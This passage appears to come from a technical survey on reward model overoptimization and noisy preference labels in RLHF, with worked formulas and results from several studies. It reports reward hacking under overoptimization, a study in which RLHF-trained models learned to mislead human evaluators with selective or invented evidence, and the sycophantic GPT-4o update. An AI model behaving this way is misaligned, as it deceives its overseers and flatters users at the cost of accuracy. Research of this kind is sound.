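If the error has a third of the variance of the gold reward, answers that score 2 on the proxy have an average gold reward of 1.5. Selecting high scores partly selects answers whose errors happen to be positive, so the proxy overstates the gain. But the average gold reward still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore connect this effect with a, which sets how steeply the gold reward rises compared with the proxy.

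The study attributes the fall mostly to a different effect, the extremal version of Goodhart's law. Optimization moves the policy toward answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the patterns the reward model learned may no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra text has stopped helping. This effect corresponds to the coefficient b, though matching effects to coefficients is an interpretation, since no experiment in the study varied the two effects separately.

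Every label in this experiment was correct, but overoptimization still occurred because a finite set of comparisons covers only some of the answers a policy can produce. This matters when choosing between clean labels and many labels, because comparisons between new kinds of answers can fix this gap in coverage, unlike more careful labeling.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, a policy under a KL penalty can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization under the penalty improves the answers.

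### Collecting labels in rounds

A developer can stop before the peak, collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the coefficients stay the same, the total reward is

k × (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

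Using k rounds adds b·d·ln k. With the invented values b = 0.2 and d = 4.5, two rounds add 0.62 and four add 1.25. Taken literally, the formula also puts the peak for k rounds k times as far out and k times as high as the peak for one round, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment on small models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled answers to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero, while fourth-round policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model stayed above zero.

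Training the reward model on all the rounds together worked best, though this result doesn't separate the benefit of fresher data from the benefit of more data. Training on only the newest round, with no more data than in the first, also clearly beat a single round. So at a fixed number of labels, comparisons of the current policy's answers were more useful than comparisons of the original policy's. Restarting the policy each round was also more reliable than continuing from the previous policy, since policies that had badly overoptimized seldom recovered.

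### A law for comparisons and KL together

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, it grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K draws, which limits the gain to σ√(2K).

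The comparisons impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and under the independence assumption they carry no information about any others. Even a perfect reading of the data can only identify the best of those 2M, for a gain of about σ√(2 ln 2M). If only a fraction p of answers suit a given prompt, the number that matters is 2pM. The smaller limit applies, and together they give

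gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this bound by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large datasets the result is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

The law implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in comparisons justifies at most about 4.6 more nats. The law doesn't give the starting budget, because p is an abstract quantity that nobody has measured.

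The proof's weak point is its assumption that comparisons carry no information about answers other than the ones compared. Reward models are useful because they generalize to answers that no one has labeled. The proof makes the formula plausible, but the evidence for using it comes from the experiments.

In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of them. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Lines in √M and M fitted less well, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571.

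A line in plain ln M reached an R² of 0.990, which is statistically indistinguishable from the proposed law. The two larger proxies favored the square root, but the difference hardly matters in practice because both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. The form also held when the team drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped 33.6 percent of them, with an R² of 0.951 for the smallest proxy. Reward therefore grows in a similar way with noisy labels, though it could still be lower at every dataset size.

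| Comparisons M | √(ln M) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.83 | – |
| 30,000 | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 0.34 |

A hundredfold increase in M raises √(ln M) by only a quarter. At a dollar per human label, the first step in the table costs $27,000, and the second costs $270,000 for a slightly smaller gain. At a cent per AI label, the second step costs $2,700, which may well be worth it.

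However, the experiment does not isolate quantity, because Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so part of the improvement must come from the variety of prompts. Collecting 600 comparisons on 600 different prompts might work much better than the curve suggests, and adding more comparisons on the same few prompts might work worse.

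The source of comparisons also matters in data from human votes, even when the quantity is fixed. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs of answers from a different website, and treated the answer with more votes as the better one. On a test of human preferences between chatbot answers, the copy trained on Stack Exchange was right 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 for Quora and 55.1 for Reddit.

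Wang and colleagues then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The loss kept falling as a power law on tests of spotting false, incomplete or irrelevant answers, but showed no trend on tests of subjective preference. They suggest that some of the preference tests favor a style, such as longer answers, while the models became more neutral about style as the data grew. Training on more Stack Exchange votes will not teach a reward model the preferences of a different group of people.

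### Errors that a gold model cannot show

A gold model's scores can differ from human judgments. For the riddle about holes and water, Gao and colleagues' gold model gave 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to an answer about a pothole that lets water damage passing vehicles, though most people would choose the sponge. Their proxies also came from the same model family as the gold model, so they may fit its scores more easily than they would fit human judgments. Aouad and colleagues used proxies and a gold model from different families, but selected from answers that a fixed model had already written. They leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

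Gold-model experiments also treat the labels as the definition of quality. If people approve of bad answers, the gold reward includes that mistake, and neither scaling law accounts for the harm. Gao and colleagues call this a second source of overoptimization and the main limitation of their study.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human approval with correctness on tasks with known answers. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs and 6.0 to 9.4 points more of the answers, but correctness barely improved. In one of the question-answering experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented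 evidence. For programs, the researchers deliberately used a weak training reward based on only the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests.

Something similar reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. Lambert recounts that the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline tests, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

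## Noisy preference labels: collect more, filter or correct

Gao, Schulman and Hilton labeled their comparisons without error, but human labelers make mistakes. A developer who doubts some labels can collect more comparisons to outweigh the errors, remove the doubtful labels, or correct them. Collecting more works against random errors, and a short calculation gives the number of extra comparisons needed.

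### The cost of random flips

Suppose concise answers win 55 percent of correctly labeled comparisons, and annotators then flip each label with probability p, regardless of the answers' content. The lead over 50 percent is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so at p = 25 percent concise answers win only 52.5 percent. *ROPO* (2024) proves the same result for DPO. At the same p, a true preference of 80 percent becomes 65 percent in the best-fitting policy.

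Label noise shrinks the lead but not the random variation in the measured win rate, which has a standard error of about 0.5/√N for N labels. For the lead to be twice the standard error, a developer needs 400 clean labels, 1,600 labels at 25 percent noise, or 10,000 at 40 percent. At a noise rate of p, N labels provide about as much information as N(1 − 2p)² clean ones.

| Labels flipped | Value of one label, in clean labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
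|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2,800 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6,300 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25,000 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100,000 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a guarantee with the same form. For a simplified class of policies, the error bound grows as 1/(1 − 2p) and shrinks as 1/√N, so matching the noise-free bound takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels.

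The rule applies to weak signals, where a single clean label provides little information. If a feature wins 90 percent of clean comparisons, a label at a 25 percent noise rate is worth only about a ninth of a clean one for measuring that 90 percent precisely. But about 20 noisy labels are enough to show that the feature helps, so needing more labels seldom matters.

### Labeling the same pair again

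Three labels can all go to one pair, or one each to three pairs. At a noise rate of p = 25 percent, the majority of three labels is wrong 15.6 percent of the time, so the majority label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.156)², or 0.47 clean labels. Three single labels are worth 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. Labeling three pairs once each is better at every noise rate, provided that new pairs cost nothing to produce.

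*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) found the same pattern in ordinary text classification and question answering. With a budget of 12,000 labels, models trained on 12,000 examples labeled once always beat models trained on 4,000 examples labeled three times. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average scores were 58.7 with single labels and 56.9 with triple labels.

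Relabeling is worthwhile when producing a pair is expensive, for example when an expert has to write the prompt. At 25 percent noise, three labels per pair are a better use of money once a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label. Relabeling can also be worthwhile when a developer can tell which labels are likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples the model fitted worst. The score rose to 59.1, though a method that modeled the noise without relabeling reached 59.2.

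Relabeling is also useful for test sets. If 25 percent of test labels are wrong at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 70 percent and one with a true accuracy of 80 percent scores 65 percent, which halves the gap between them.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They conclude that performance is largely unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of labels are flipped. With 30 percent flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy.

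That conclusion is somewhat generous, because guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy. A reward model that peaks at 70 percent accuracy and keeps 79 percent of it scores about 55 percent, only about 5 points better than guessing. The 79 percent figure was the lowest, and came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. Most of the others were above 90 percent.

At Google, Yang Gao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the overoptimization formulas) evaluated a trained policy's answers instead. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model on labels from an 11-billion-parameter gold model, after adding a chosen amount of noise to the labels. They then used the gold model to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat those of the starting model. Below 30 percent noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent,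 the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy at 45 percent noise but made it worse at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information.

The two studies mostly describe different parts of the same range of noise. Both found modest losses at moderate noise, and the steep fall in the Google study begins at the highest noise level for which Shen and colleagues claim robustness. The effective-sample rule may explain this pattern. Under that rule, going from no noise to 10 percent removes 36 percent of the data's value, but going from 30 to 40 percent removes three quarters of what is left, as does going from 40 to 45 percent. Since reward grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, as in Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, a large dataset can lose much of its value before the policy gets noticeably worse.

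The choice of measure may explain some of the remaining difference. Shen and colleagues found that flipped labels pushed the reward model's predictions toward 50 percent without usually reversing them. Accuracy counts a prediction of 51 percent as fully correct, so it hides this loss of confidence. DPO turns the learned preference directly into a change in the policy, so a weaker preference produces a smaller change. This explanation is a hypothesis, since neither study took both measurements on the same models and labels.

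The type of reward model matters too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared the standard type with a simple classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The standard type did better only when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. In a separate test with 5,000 to 40,000 labels, the classifier did better at every size.

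Random noise is only one reason a large dataset can perform poorly. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Random flips alone could explain this only if at least 37 percent of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong, even assuming PKU-SafeRLHF had no errors. The Cleanlab estimate of 39 percent would be enough, but it is probably inflated. Shen and colleagues instead point to the datasets' composition. PKU-SafeRLHF did best on safety questions at every size, while HH-RLHF did best on reasoning.

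### Several reward models trained on the same noisy labels

Noise also makes a reward model easier to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with 25 percent of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

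Suppose five models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 6.0, and all score another answer 2.5 (the scores are invented). The first answer has the higher mean, 2.8 to 2.5, because of a single outlier. It ranks lower if we compare the lowest scores, 1.9 to 2.5, or subtract half the variance from each mean, 1.5 to 2.5.

With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling with an ensemble of reward models ended with a gold reward up to about 75 percent higher than with a single reward model, compared with up to 30 percent higher without noise. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization on noisy labels, while the two cautious methods prevented it, even at 12,500 samples. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

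An ensemble reduces the need for labels but not for computation, and it helps only where its members disagree. Coste and colleagues gave all five models the same labels, so if annotators had consistently favored long answers, all five models would probably have learned to favor them too.

### Filtering by confidence

Yang Gao and colleagues also tested whether removing doubtful pairs helps. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between two answers' gold scores into a probability, and kept only pairs whose probability was above a threshold. Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold removed almost 20 percent of the data. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half, yet it consistently improved the policy when errors were concentrated on close pairs.

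The filter did not help against purely random flips. It selected pairs by the size of the gap, not by whether the label matched the gold score, so the noise rate among the remaining pairs stayed the same. A threshold of 0.99 made the policy worse under every kind of noise because too little data remained. The successful results are also optimistic, because the filter used the gold model's scores, while a real developer has only a proxy trained on the noisy labels.

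The effective-sample rule gives a rough break-even point for filtering. Each pair in a dataset with 30 percent noise is worth 0.16 clean labels. If a filter keeps 45 percent of the pairs, the noise among them has to fall below about 20 percent to make up for the lost data.

Filtering can also change what a dataset covers. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in five public preference datasets against an independent reward model. Only 70 to 80 percent of the labels in four of the datasets matched the reward model's rankings. The team then combined the five datasets, keeping pairs with good prompts, high-scoring preferred responses and labels that matched those rankings. Training on the resulting 170,000 pairs gave slightly better average results than training on the best original dataset, but worse instruction following. Requests for information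 made up 28.5 percent of the new mixture, compared with 48.6 percent of that original dataset.

The team then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. The final mixture was 30 percent smaller than the best original dataset and raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 53.96 to 56.04. About 0.7 points of that gain came with the last 3,000 pairs, which the original quality filter would have rejected.

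### Skywork-Reward-V2: checking labels with people and models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the largest curation project among these studies. They gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million after a two-stage process.

In the first stage, a language model wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators used these notes to check a small set of labels. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human-checked set. For each failure, they looked for up to eight similar unchecked pairs and had several language models label them, with human-checked examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million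 pairs.

The second stage used no further human labor. The team kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its original label, and otherwise used language models to decide. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-checked labels alone as a further check.

In tests on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave a reward model no better than the one trained on the initial seed data, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8 percent of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Using so few pairs reduces only the training work, because the team still had to build and run the whole curation process to get them.

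Random label flips probably don't explain why the unchecked data failed. Even with 40 percent of the labels flipped, 12 million pairs would be as useful as 480,000 clean ones, several times the seed set of about 80,000. More likely, the labels shared systematic errors, repeated what the model had already learned from the seed data, or had little to do with the tests. Language models had labeled much of the public data, and having more language models filter it raised the score by only 0.1 points. Showing the filtering models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points.

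Human checking helped most when the annotators had good information. Liu and colleagues gave the same annotators three comparable sets of pairs. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and by 3.2 when they had both the notes and tools. The sets differed by up to 0.6 points before checking, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is unlikely to be. Three annotators who vote quickly on whether a program works may all miss the same bug, which running the program would reveal.

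The team also found that swapping the winner and loser in rejected pairs was better than discarding them. Adding swapped pairs from the 14 million rejects raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping helps when most rejected labels are wrong, but not when only half are. If 80 percent are wrong, swapping leaves 20 percent wrong, and each swapped pair is worth 0.36 clean labels, while a discarded pair contributes nothing.

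### Correcting the loss instead of the labels

A developer who knows the noise rate can leave the labels alone and change the training loss. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss with

[(1 − p) × loss with the given label − p × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2p).

For a pair whose better answer leads by one point of reward, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. At p = 25 percent, the corrected values are −0.19 and 1.81. Three quarters of the labels are correct, so the average is 0.31, the same as the loss on clean labels. The correction undoes the shrinkage toward 50 percent, but it can't restore the lost information, and the factor of 1/(1 − 2p) remains in the error bound.

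This version assumes that every pair has the same noise rate. If half of 10,000 labels have 10 percent noise and the rest have 40 percent, they are worth 2,500 clean labels when weighted equally. Dropping the noisier half raises the value to 3,200, and keeping that half at a quarter of the other half's weight raises it to 3,400. So even the noisier labels are worth keeping if the developer can tell how noisy they are and weight them accordingly.

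*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of clean labels to estimate a noise rate for each answer. The labels are good-or-bad ratings of single answers, like a thumbs-up, rather than comparisons. A model predicts how likely each answer is to be rated bad if it is good, or good if it is bad. The team uses these predictions to reconstruct the true ratings and adjusts the model until the reconstructed ratings match the clean ones on similar answers. They then train a reward model on all the noisy ratings, with a loss corrected for the estimated noise.

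In the tests, 5 percent of the ratings were clean and the team corrupted the rest. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
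| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The correction also improved policies trained with the reward model. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 for safety on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, with CleanRM's reward model and 0.665 with the uncorrected one.

Much of the gain over no correction comes from estimating noise separately for each answer, but the lead over the best competitor is small on UltraFeedback. The main comparison also omits a reward model trained on only the clean 5 percent, so it doesn't show how much the noisy 95 percent contributed. Pan and colleagues simulated the noise and left comparisons to future work. Real errors may be harder to predict from an answer's content.

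### Systematic error and the GPT-4o update

More data doesn't remove errors that consistently favor the same kind of answer. Suppose a flattering answer is worse than a frank one, but users prefer it 55 percent of the time. With 100 votes, the frank answer may come out ahead by luck. With a million, the reward model will almost certainly learn to favor flattery. A filter trained on the same votes won't help, because it will treat votes for the frank answer as the errors.

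The flattering GPT-4o update shows how such a preference can reach a finished product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that combines several weighted reward signals. The update added user ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that these ratings can favor agreeable answers, and believed that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

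Changing the weights can reverse what a model learns, even if no rating changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, and the user signal scores it two points above (again, invented figures). The flattering reply is 0.4 points behind with weights of 80 and 20 percent, but 0.2 points ahead with weights of 60 and 40 percent.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that changes to memory and fresher data may have contributed to the problem along with the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Collecting more thumbs-up ratings would not have fixed that, because the company needed a different kind of evidence. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look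 good.

### Disagreement that is not an error

Filtering and correction both assume that each pair has a correct label. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They treat the practical reply as truly better and a vote for reassurance as a possible error. But some people want reassurance, and their votes accurately reflect their preferences.

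If 60 percent of people prefer a practical reply to a reassuring one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the practical reply a lead of 0.41 points. Relabeling every such pair with the majority's choice makes the preference look unanimous, so training keeps widening the gap. The optimized policy may then stop offering reassurance, even to users who would have chosen it. A confidence filter with a threshold of 0.8 removes these pairs entirely, so the reward model is trained without these examples of how people weigh practical help against reassurance.

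Close pairs can also be the most informative. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited labeling budget produced better results when spent on pairs with small predicted differences in reward. A confidence filter removes these pairs first. That experiment used a simulated annotator and counted every pair as equally costly to label. Real annotators take longer over close pairs and make more mistakes on them, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

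A developer can separate the two kinds of disagreement by showing some disputed pairs to the same annotators again after a delay. Mistaken votes will often change, while a settled preference for reassurance should reappear. If the split persists, keeping every vote preserves how many annotators favored each reply, and recording who cast each vote lets the developer learn which users want which reply.
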